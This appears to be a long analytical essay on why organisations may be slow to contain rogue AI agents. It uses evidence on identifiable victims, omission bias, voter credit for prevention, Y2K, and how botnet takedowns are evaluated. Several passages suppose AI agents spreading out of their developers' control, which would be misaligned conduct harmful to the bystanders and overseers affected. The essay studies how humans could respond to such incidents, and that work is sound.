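Naming both patients presumably made participants more sympathetic to the younger man too, yet it still favoured the one already on the machine. The effect might be larger in containment, where responders can name the bystanders but not the people they would save. However, two of the three results only just reached significance, which is often a warning sign in this field, and suspending a $100 account is very different from disconnecting a dying man.

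Ritov and Zamir (2014), in *Affirmative action and other group tradeoff policies*, found the same pattern with lower stakes. In five experiments, they compared hypothetical policies that had the same total harms and benefits and differed only in whether the losers were identifiable. Support was lower when they were, even for policies that had nothing to do with civil rights. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to the first premise, since only the visibility of the losses changed.

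If the effect is real, it should be weaker when people write policies than when they handle cases. As Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017) note in *Law and Identifiability*, legislators usually make rules for people they can't identify, while judges deal with particular individuals. Staff writing a cloud provider's general policy on suspensions would be like legislators, and an employee answering an appeal would be more like a judge. In one of the ventilator experiments, participants given a hypothetical future case were about as willing to move the machine as those given unnamed patients in the present.

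### Three other reasons to spare bystanders

Bystanders differ from the beneficiaries of containment in several ways besides being identifiable, and some of these differences probably matter more.

Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than harm allowed by doing nothing, has the best support. Ritov and Garcia's third experiment, with 469 participants, allows a rough comparison between its effect and that of naming the patients. Half the participants read that the old man was already on the ventilator, so saving the younger one meant disconnecting him. The other half read that both patients arrived together and neither was on the ventilator. On a seven-point scale of willingness to favour the younger man, the average rose by about half a point when the names were removed and by about a full point when nobody had to be disconnected. The second difference explained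 roughly five times as much of the variation in answers (7.8% against 1.6%).

The comparison is imperfect because the two halves answered slightly different questions. The article also gives an average of 4.64 for the group with no patient on the machine, which cannot be right if the named and unnamed halves averaged 4.94 and 5.39, as it reports. Its averages for the four subgroups imply about 5.2. Either way, having to act against somebody apparently mattered more than knowing his name.

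For a responder, suspending an account is an act, and leaving a rogue AI running is usually an omission. Omission bias would therefore make responders reluctant to harm bystanders even if they knew of them only as statistics. Some people would deny that this is a bias, because they believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Even so, a responder who follows this view will often under-respond, because it doesn't weigh all costs and benefits equally. The tendency also depends on what people regard as doing nothing. If accounts stopped automatically whenever a detector fired, the person who switched them back on would be the one acting.

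A second difference is that a suspended customer has definitely lost something, while the averted harm might never have occurred. Giving uncertain harm less weight is partly justified, because the social threshold already discounts harm by its probability. Decision-makers would under-respond only if they discounted it further. Jenni and Loewenstein found only weak evidence that certainty explains the identifiable victim effect. Their result on proportions seems more relevant. A business that loses its only account loses everything it had with the provider, whereas $500 million of averted harm spread over 50 million people comes to $10 each.

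Finally, bystanders can complain. In the donation experiments the recipients were silent, so any effect had to come from the donor's feelings. Suspended customers can write to journalists, cancel subscriptions or sue, so even a manager who felt no sympathy for them would have reasons to avoid provoking them. People who were spared an attack don't know that they benefited, so they can't put equal pressure on the manager in favour of containment. This imbalance raises b even without the identifiable victim effect, and it should be larger where bystanders are organised.

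### When the wrongdoer has a name

Identification could also favour containment. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when the identification revealed nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the difference. Small and Loewenstein proposed that emotional reactions, whether pity or anger, are stronger towards a definite target.

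A rogue AI with a well-known product name might then attract harsher treatment than "some automated activity" on a network. Anger at the system could make the public more willing to accept containment costs, or more willing to blame a responder who left it running, which would raise k. But early in an incident, investigators may not know which model is responsible. In that case, the anger would come late, when containment costs may already have risen.

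The evidence on human offenders is also mixed. *What's in a Name?* (Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, 2019) reports three experiments, with 3,988 participants, on sexual harassment, where the two sides usually dispute the facts. Identified victims gained no extra support, and people judged identified offenders less blameworthy than unidentified ones. The paper notes that most earlier research had dealt with donations or with cases where the facts were undisputed.

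A rogue AI incident could easily fall into the contested category. The developer may call it a malfunction, critics such as Higgins would blame the company rather than the model, and millions of people may know the model as a helpful assistant. All of these experiments concerned human wrongdoers, so we can only guess whether naming a piece of software would make people angrier or more forgiving.

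### The Google account ban of November 2026

A recent case shows how quickly one visible bystander can get a response. On November 28, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. According to Sharma's *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026), he had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's app for coding with AI agents. Steve Ruiz, founder of the software company Tldraw, replied that he was now terrified of using his subscription to Gemini, Google's AI model. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind promised Ruiz a fix, and Noah had his account back within a day.

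A second complaint kept the story going. Ed Andersen, another developer, wrote that trying to buy fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google Payments account, which cut off his advertising and YouTube income. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, shared the post, and Elon Musk shared Sweeney's. Early on November 30, Google admitted that its anti-hijacking systems had suspended Noah by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with his use of AI. It also said it was greatly expanding text-message verification so that more users could recover suspended accounts themselves.

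This case supports the first premise less strongly than it seems to, because no rogue AI was involved and, by Google's account, the suspension averted no harm, so reversing it was correct. The reversal would be evidence of under-response only if Google had also relaxed its checks so far that the extra hijackings outweighed the benefit to wrongly suspended users. Text-message recovery might instead make false alarms less harmful while leaving the detector just as sensitive. That would lower C in the model and make containment easier to justify.

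The case also doesn't show that identifiability moved Google. The company can look up the owner of almost any account it suspends, but Sharma observes that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form. Noah had an audience and a direct contact at Google DeepMind. The developers who read his post were also customers, and several announced that they would keep Gemini away from their main accounts or avoid Google's models for months. Sympathy, embarrassment and fear of losing business would each have favored the same response, and a single case can't separate their effects. We also hear about the suspensions that went viral and not about the ones that Google handled slowly or never reversed.

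### Which version of the premise survives

The first premise of the case for under-response is weak if it is read as a psychological claim that decision-makers give extra weight to anyone they can identify. A better version is that containment requires the responder to harm people by its own action, and that some of those people can harm the responder by publicizing their losses. Omission bias supports the first part, and the Google case illustrates the second.

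The revised premise implies that the same company could contain too slowly when the bystanders are well connected and too readily when they are obscure. Suppose containment would cost bystanders $20 million in either of two incidents, with the social threshold at 4% and k at 0.1. In one incident the bystanders are software developers with large followings, so b is 1 and the responder waits for a 40% probability of serious harm. In the other they are small traders in a country where the provider has no office and will hear from few journalists. If b there is only 0.05, the responder acts at 2%, half the social threshold. A company could check for this pattern in its own records by comparing how long mistakenly suspended users with and without an audience wait to get their accounts back.

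## Do voters and officials reward prevention?

A responder's threshold depends as much on the credit it expects for preventing harm (k) as on the blame it expects from bystanders (b). Most of the evidence on k comes from elections. It suggests voters give little credit for prevention they don't notice, but will support even drastic measures when they can see the threat. Early containment of a rogue AI would often happen before the public could see the threat.

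### Two paradoxes with one name

People use "prevention paradox" for two different ideas. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original one in the 1980s. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains that a policy can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each individual. If a million people changed their diet and 1,000 of them avoided a fatal heart attack, the policy would be a great success, but each participant would have had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of benefiting, so anyone who expected little personal benefit would be right.

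During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people used the name "prevention paradox" for the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated and the prevention look needless. Concluding that the danger was exaggerated because no harm occurred is a mistake, since it ignores the effect of the prevention. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a group of agents is dangerous, and a provider shuts them all down before they do any harm. No harm follows, but that would be true whether or not the agents were dangerous, so an observer should still put the chance at 20%.

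The case for under-response uses both ideas. Rose's paradox explains why the people whom containment protects have little reason to campaign for it, even if they understand it perfectly. The preparedness paradox explains why voters and regulators who care about the whole population don't add up the small benefits and thank the responder. Good evidence of averted harm would correct the preparedness paradox but not Rose's. The preparedness paradox should matter most after an earlier success, although a responder might anticipate it in the first incident.

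### American voters and disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention. It combines presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in more than 3,000 US counties. After removing national swings, it compares each county with itself over time to see whether the president's party did better when federal spending there had been higher in the previous three years.

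The incumbent president's party did better where more had been spent on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. This was true even of projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion over which president had paid for them doesn't seem to explain it.

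Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra $6.7 million prevented $49.4 million of damage in a single election cycle, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Including later years raises this to about $15. The single-cycle figure could plausibly range from under $2 to about $13, and it is an average, so the next project would probably return less. Still, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

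In these results, voters rewarded only the relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Like preparedness spending, collective relief such as clearing debris earned no detectable reward, and 99.6% of preparedness spending was itself collective. Voters may simply have been responding to receiving money, so the results don't quite show that they ignore averted harm.

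The contrast also looks sharper than it is because the estimates are for roughly proportional changes in spending, and the preparedness budget was tiny. In the 2000 election cycle, an extra $1 per person would have increased relief by 3% and preparedness by 63%. The margin of error is wide enough that an extra dollar of preparedness might have won as many votes as an extra dollar of relief.

Later research also shows that voters judge how officials handle disasters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but that the officials' response matters far more. Evidence for the earlier finding on preparedness is less consistent. Hartmann's *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (2023) describes research on Brazilian droughts in which voters rewarded the president's party for spending on both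 relief and preparedness, though the effect of relief was larger and more robust.

### Do voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would do the opposite. Participants also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

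Survey answers like these don't commit respondents to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums from 1990 to 2022 that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections and that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with about 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The sample is small and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, but the result is evidence against the idea that voters are hostile to prevention. Short said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties, and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid.

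Hartmann suggests that voters also doubt whether prevention will work. He asked 810 people in flood-prone villages in southern Malawi to choose between pairs of imaginary politicians. They rewarded work on relief more than work on a preparedness plan. But when they were told that the plan had limited the flood damage, they rewarded that success about as much as relief that had reached the village. This is encouraging, but the participants were given the plan's success as a fact, while real voters would have to trust someone's claim that it had worked.

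Distrust of prevention spending can also be rational. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who re-elect politicians they know spend too little on prevention. As Hartmann explains it, voters can't tell how much prevention they need, and corrupt politicians like prevention projects because they can profit from them, so a politician who spends heavily looks more likely to be corrupt. A platform that suspended a rival company's AI agents could similarly be suspected of acting for its own gain, even if the agents were dangerous.

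Whether the public dislikes prevention, doubts it or hasn't heard of it, k is low. The reason therefore hardly matters to a responder deciding today, but it matters a great deal for what might raise k. Healy and Malhotra give the suggestive example of Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that brought local businesses and community leaders into disaster preparation. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could explain that.

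### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Politicians may care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, attributes this to voters' negativity bias, a tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward decisions off the agenda, finding scapegoats and handing decisions to others. In a rogue AI incident, a government might leave it to the AI company to shut down the rogue agents, and the agents would keep spreading while the company waited for a court order.

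But fear of blame doesn't always favour waiting, because officials can also be blamed for disasters. *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* notes that controversy can follow both from decisions that deliberately impose losses, such as pension cuts, and from failures to confront threats such as terrorist attacks. An official's choice may depend largely on which loss people could trace back to them. Harm from waiting may be harder to trace than a signed and dated suspension order that angers customers, because the harm may come months later, after several other people have also made mistakes.

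In the cloud provider example, the social threshold is 4%. The person in charge might be blamed for the full cost of containment and get no thanks for success, but take the full blame for any avoidable disaster that people traced to the decision. If the chance of people tracing such a disaster to the decision is one in ten, k is 0.1 and the person's threshold is 40%, as before. If the chance is nine in ten, the threshold drops to about 4.4%. A written warning that investigators are sure to find later might therefore encourage early containment more than public gratitude could.

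Officials may also overestimate the political cost of admitting responsibility. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that leaders who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. But the experiments compared ways of talking about a crisis, so they don't show that acting is politically safer than waiting.

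### Why lockdowns were popular at first

The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 are probably the best counter-example to the argument that governments under-respond. Governments imposed large and obvious burdens on nearly everybody to prevent deaths that nobody could ever identify. If voters generally punished governments for doing this, support for those governments should have fallen.

Political support for governments rose after seven Western European countries locked down in March 2020. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support*, already had a survey running at the time, so they compared people who answered before their country's lockdown with people who answered after it. Voting intentions for the party of the prime minister or president were about 4 percentage points higher afterwards. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each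 rose by about 3% of the scale. Closing schools and workplaces had no detectable effect.

Bol and colleagues conclude that citizens understood the need for lockdowns and rewarded the governments that imposed them. They found little sign that support simply rose with deaths or over time, as it might if people were rallying around their leaders in a crisis. But the last answers came at most three weeks into a lockdown, when nobody could yet know how many lives it had saved. People were probably rewarding a decisive response to a threat they could already see, rather than giving credit for averted harm.

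The goodwill may not have lasted long. *The COVID-19 lockdown paradox* notes hints of public impatience as economies deteriorated. A lockdown also differs from most containment because the people it restricted could expect some protection from it. For example, a small business that loses its cloud account because rogue agents are attacking somebody else's bank gets almost nothing in return.

### The year-2000 problem

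Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent years finding and repairing these programs. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for the worldwide cost. Companies repeatedly underestimated the cost of their own repairs. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* shows AT&T's estimate rising from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

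The Y2K failures were mostly minor. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, passed on reports of a computer that mixed up customers' orders and of another, at a dentist's office, that refused appointments for 2000 and then crashed, destroying patients' records. The Senate committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". According to Slate, however, most people who had worried about the problem were embarrassed and wanted to distance themselves from what now looked like a boondoggle. The Senate committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and Slate found that nobody else had investigated since.

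Some politicians did defend the Y2K spending. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that a House subcommittee concluded federal agencies had not wasted the $8 billion or more they spent. Its chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. This is weak evidence, because board members would have looked far worse if their company had failed after ignoring the warnings than if it had overspent along with everyone else.

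A better test would compare organisations that made repairs with similar ones that did not, but few large American organisations had made none. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Everyone in Scotland drinks soft water, so a study confined to Scotland could never show whether it is harmful. Researchers have to compare regions with different water.

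Sceptics make that kind of comparison when they point to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which did much less about the year-2000 problem and also reported few serious failures. But the reports may be incomplete. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate Special Committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. In 1999 the committee had also complained that companies worried about their image were playing down real problems while false rumours of massive test failures circulated online.

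Even a perfect comparison with doing nothing would not settle the dispute, because the realistic alternative was to repair the most important systems in advance and fix the rest when they broke. If a third of the money went on essential repairs and the rest was wasted, the new year would have been just as quiet. The danger could therefore have been real even if much of the spending was unnecessary.

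The case supports the claim that successful prevention earns little gratitude, but not that responders do too little as a result, because organisations spent the money anyway. They had a public deadline and would have had no excuse for missing it, and they would have suffered much of the damage themselves. The repairs also harmed few bystanders. A responder facing a rogue AI usually has no deadline, and may have to hurt its own customers to protect strangers.

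### Would early containment earn credit?

Prevention seems to earn credit when people can already see the threat, believe the measure works, know who is responsible for it, and don't suspect that person's motives. Early containment of a rogue AI would meet some of these conditions better than others.

Making the risk visible is the hardest part of winning support for prevention, but a disaster elsewhere can do it. Experts had warned for years about weak levees in California's Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. California's voters then approved $4.1 billion of flood-control bonds with 64% of the vote. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not protect. The AI incidents of 2026 and the web security scare that October may also have created support for prevention.

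Such support can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern, although the two surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the decline.

Responders may find it easier to show that they prevented harm from AI agents than from storms or computer bugs. Agents can leave behind logs, stolen passwords and half-finished attacks, which a responder could publish or show to an independent investigator. This evidence would show what the agents had done and perhaps what they were trying to do, but not how far they would have got. A cloud provider that caught somebody else's agents might be glad to publish it, but the developer has a reason to keep quiet, because publishing would mean admitting that it had lost control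 of them.

The election studies are a better guide to governments than to the companies that would usually have to act first. Voters can reward a government for prevention, but they don't elect cloud providers. A provider would need credit from its customers, and the customers who hear most about a suspension are the ones who lost their accounts.

All this suggests that k is lowest in the first days of an incident, when containment costs are also lowest, and rises as the damage becomes visible. In the earlier example of spreading agents, the responder's threshold starts at 40%. Suppose visible damage raises k from 0.1 to 0.5 after four weeks, while b stays at 1. The social threshold is then 16% and the responder's is 32%, so the responder is more willing to act than at the start, even though containment costs have quadrupled. If the public took eight weeks to notice the damage, the responder's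 threshold would by then be 128%, and no amount of evidence would persuade it to act.

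## How can harm that never happened be measured?

To calculate how much harm containment averted, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. They base the estimate on something they can observe, such as a harmful network's past or a similar place where nobody intervened.

The best evidence on how well prevented harm can be measured comes from takedowns, which are coordinated operations to disable the servers, domains or accounts that a harmful network depends on. Many have targeted botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Careful studies usually find that harm does fall for weeks or months, a much smaller effect than official figures tend to suggest.

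### Before and after

The simplest method compares harm before and after a takedown, assuming that the earlier trend would have continued without it. Collier, Thomas and colleagues used this method in *Booting the Booters* to evaluate police action against booters, websites that typically charge $10 to $20 a month to flood victims' internet connections with traffic. Such a flood is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

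The researchers had five years of records from honeypots, decoy machines that attackers mistake for servers they can exploit. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth, the time of year and the date of Easter, because attacks vary with the school holidays. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests. Attacks were then 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. When the discussion site HackForums closed its booter market in October 2016, the drop was 30% and lasted 13 weeks. The seizure of Webstresser, the biggest booter of its time, cut attacks by 21% for only three weeks.

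Multiplying each drop in attacks by its length gives a rough measure of the attacks averted. HackForums averted the most, about 3.9 weeks' worth of normal attacks, by closing a marketplace after a phone call from an FBI agent. The FBI operation averted about 3.2 weeks' worth and the Webstresser seizure about 0.6.

Researchers using this method can easily credit the police for a coincidence. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend, then matched them to known events. One of the deepest dips, 40% for eight weeks, came after a court sentenced a creator of the Mirai botnet, though other court cases had no consistent effect. The researchers suspect that other events were disrupting the market at the time. Starting from the dips also makes interventions look more effective than they are, unless readers remember the interventions that matched no dip.

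*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those in business. The volume of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. The seizure of 13 more domains in May 2023 had no clear effect.

Vu and colleagues used four separate sets of records, which give different sizes for the first drop. The coefficients in their models imply drops of 43% and 39% at two honeypot networks, 16% for the same type of attack in data from the security company Netscout, and 13% in the totals that booters advertise. The 39% estimate is itself very uncertain, with a margin of error from 3% to 62%.

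The estimate is harder to trust because police like to act just before Christmas, when many gamers are at home but attacks often dip anyway. The model gives a 39% drop after the takedown in one honeypot network's data, but it also gives a 37% drop in the same data around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The other honeypot network recorded no such dip in 2021, so the takedown probably had some effect. Vu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound.

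### Comparison groups

A comparison group can help separate the effect of a takedown from seasonal changes. The researcher finds people or places that the takedown did not affect and assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. After the FBI's operation in December 2018, attacks on American addresses fell by 49%, while attacks on French ones fell by a statistically insignificant 1%. France may have been insulated by its large market of French-language booters. Both countries celebrate Christmas, so the contrast is good evidence that the FBI's operation, rather than the holiday, caused much of the American drop.

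Collier and colleagues found an even cleaner comparison in an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show warnings to people in the UK who searched for booters. On an index with the same starting level for both countries, the growth trend in attacks on the UK fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the trend for the US rose from 5.3 to 6.8. If the UK trend would otherwise have risen by 1.5 too, the advertisements lowered it by 4.8. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but the effect faded soon after they stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

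Most takedowns affect many countries at once, so they don't leave such a convenient comparison group untouched. They can also increase harm to that group. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% after the Webstresser seizure, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it. A researcher who treated the Netherlands as unaffected would have greatly exaggerated the benefit elsewhere. An estimate of the harm averted should also subtract any harm that containment provokes, such as these extra attacks.

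### Counting infected machines

Defenders can sometimes count a botnet's machines directly by setting up a sinkhole. Infected computers regularly contact a control server for instructions, so defenders take over the addresses the computers contact and receive those messages instead.

The longest study of this kind concerns Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried 250 new web addresses a day, and a later version chose from 50,000. A group of companies and researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses and registered or blocked them before the criminals behind it could use them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed records from the sinkhole, the servers that received the infected machines' connections, for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. After the infection peaked,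 the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year, so it took about a year and a half to halve. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that machines in those countries recovered any faster. In their reports, the centres had measured success partly by counting website visitors and clean-ups, but neither count measures how many machines would have recovered anyway.

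Sinkholes record internet addresses, and one machine can use many. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber might keep the same one for months. Counting a week's addresses would have made Germany look far more infected than it was, so Asghari and colleagues counted addresses per hour. Hourly counts missed machines that were switched off, but they allowed a fair comparison of trends.

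News reports on the takedown of the Sality botnet in August 2026 show how much an estimate of prevented harm depends on what is counted. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives a peak of up to one million machines and more than 11 million addresses over the botnet's lifetime. TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* gives the much lower figure in its title. These numbers probably describe different things, so each may be correct. If each were treated as a count of machines causing $50 of harm a month, they would imply monthly harm of $50 million, $550 million and $750,000 respectively.

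Researchers without a sinkhole can estimate a botnet's size from two partial counts. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, compared the machines that sent spam to an American university with those that sent it to a company in Tokyo. If N(A) and N(B) are the numbers seen at each site and N(A,B) is the number seen at both, the estimated total is

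N = N(A) × N(B) ÷ N(A,B).

If each site saw 100,000 machines and 40,000 appeared at both, the estimated total would be 250,000. Mori and colleagues estimated that Srizbi, then the largest spamming botnet, had 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day in April 2008. This method assumes that a machine seen at one site is no more likely than any other to be seen at the second. If some machines send more spam to everybody, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

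Even a perfect count of infected machines is a poor measure of harm. Conficker's creators had lost control of nearly all their machines, so the million still infected were doing little damage through Conficker. But those machines were still vulnerable to other criminals. About 15% of the addresses in the newer GameOver Zeus botnet also appeared in Conficker's records, or 6% when compared day by day. Internet providers that ignored Conficker because it seemed harmless therefore missed a useful warning about their customers.

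### Losses per machine

Researchers convert a count of machines into a sum of money by multiplying it by the average loss per machine. This assumes that the sampled machines resemble the rest and that the average will stay the same. Both assumptions are doubtful, because a few victims often suffer most of the losses.

The US Department of Justice's figures for Gootloader, a program that gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' computers, show why the average loss can be a poor guide to how much harm a cleanup prevents. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, reports at least 25,000 infected computers, at least 44 American ransomware victims and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. The losses average around $1,150 per infected computer. But if ransomware caused all the losses and those 44 were the only victims, they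 lost an average of about $650,000 each and everyone else lost nothing. Cleaning 1,000 randomly chosen computers might then prevent one or two of those losses, or none.

Conficker gives a very different average. Its operators briefly used it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought the software through a scheme worth $72 million. A contemporary estimate put the botnet at more than 10 million machines, so the average was about $7 per machine. An average from one botnet would therefore be a bad guide to another, and probably a worse one to a network of AI agents.

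Counting attacks or messages instead of machines doesn't solve the problem. In November 2008 two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined email at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider's filters rejected as many as 900,000 messages on some days because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards they rejected only about 50,000 a day, a 94% drop in spam that had never reached anybody. Spam from blacklisted senders also fell by more than the total, so the overall drop probably overstates how much less junk people had to read.

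### Rebound and displacement

Harm can return through rebound, when the original network recovers, or through displacement, when its users or operators move to other networks. Researchers who follow only the original network will miss displacement.

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 came back online under new domains, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Judged by traffic to these sites, the operation was a lasting success. However, total attacks recovered in about six weeks, probably because customers went to other booters or found other ways to attack.

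Disconnecting McColo had a larger effect, which also wore off. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that the botnets McColo hosted had sent more than 75% of the world's spam. Volumes began rising again after two weeks and returned to their old level by the following April. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction.

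Mori and colleagues found that by April 2009 spam had almost returned to its earlier level at one research site, but was still about half its peak at the company in Tokyo. They suspect that spammers were moving from Srizbi to other botnets. At the company, Srizbi's spam fell from between 5 and 11 million messages a month in mid-2008 to under one million in early 2009. Spam from other Windows computers rose from 9.5 million in January to 12.2 million in March. This rise fits their suspicion, but those computers had already been sending 11 to 13 million a month before the shutdown, so their spam may only have been returning to its earlier level.

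Emotet, a botnet that criminals hired to deliver their malware, took longer to return. Police from several countries seized its servers in January 2021, and in April they used their control of the network to delete the program from infected machines. By mid-November it was back, and another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers. The ten-month absence doesn't show how much harm the takedown averted, because Emotet's customers could hire other botnets in the meantime.

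Evidence on more recent operations is thinner. Vu and colleagues note that the ransomware group LockBit resurfaced a week after an international takedown in 2024, and that one kind of scanning fell after the takedown of the Moobot botnet the same year, but not by a statistically significant amount. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024, has been followed mostly by announcements rather than evaluations. In June 2026 it hit Amadey and StealC, two programs used to infect computers and steal from them. Politie's *Operation Endgame*, a notice from the Dutch police, says this took them offline "once again". Otto reports that investigators dismantled another 102 StealC servers in November. They may have missed some of these in June, but at least some were probably new.

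DanaBot, another target of the campaign, also resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. After the campaign disrupted a password-stealing service called Rhadamanthys in November 2025, most of its users seemed to be moving to competitors such as Vidar, according to an analysis that Khushal posted on a security forum. If so, the takedown badly damaged Rhadamanthys but prevented much less theft than its collapse would suggest.

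Investigators probably have the data for a better estimate. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports that police obtained almost 30 million passwords and other credentials that StealC had stolen between 4 July 2025 and 16 June 2026, or about 2.6 million a month. If investigators published the same figure for the months after the June takedown, outsiders could see how far theft fell and how fast it recovered. Outsiders would also need figures for Vidar and other rivals to see whether criminals had switched to them.

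### Past losses and a worked example

Officials usually describe a network's importance by what it has already done. In November 2026 the Dutch police said in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) that the criminals behind the networks hit by Endgame had claimed millions of victims since 2018. The Department of Justice put losses from Gootloader at $28.8 million. Both figures measure past harm, not harm averted, but when announcements contain no other measure of the benefit, readers are likely to treat past losses as money saved.

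An invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a botnet has 100,000 machines, and each causes $50 of harm a month, for a total of $5 million. A takedown immediately cuts its activity by 60%, or $3 million a month, and the activity then recovers steadily over six months. The saving shrinks from $3 million a month to nothing, so the average is $1.5 million:

harm averted = ½ × $3 million × 6 = $9 million.

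A press office that multiplied the monthly harm by twelve would announce a saving of $60 million a year. If a third of the suppressed activity moved to other networks, the true saving would be $6 million.

| What would have happened, and what did | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| All activity stops for a year | $60 million |
| 60% cut, six-month recovery | $9 million |
| The same, with a third of the suppressed activity moving elsewhere | $6 million |
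| 60% cut, six-week recovery, no displacement | $2.25 million |
| 60% cut, six-month recovery, but harm would otherwise have doubled in that time | $12 million |
| 60% cut, six-month recovery, but the botnet was already dying out over that time | $6 million |

The last two rows depend entirely on what would have happened without the takedown. The takedown has the same proportional effect in both, but it averts twice as much harm if the botnet was growing as if it was shrinking.

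The $60 million claim amounts to setting e, the share of harm that containment averts in the earlier formula for the action threshold, at 100%. Over the year, e is really 15%, or 10% with displacement. If the takedown cost bystanders $20 million, it would seem worthwhile based on the announced figure but would actually do more harm than good. Exaggerated official claims can therefore encourage over-response, even though averted harm is invisible.

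If each takedown worked as well as the first, two a year would avert $18 million in harm before accounting for displacement. Four a year would keep activity 45% below normal on average and avert $27 million. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the second wave against booters came less than five months after the first and had little measurable effect.

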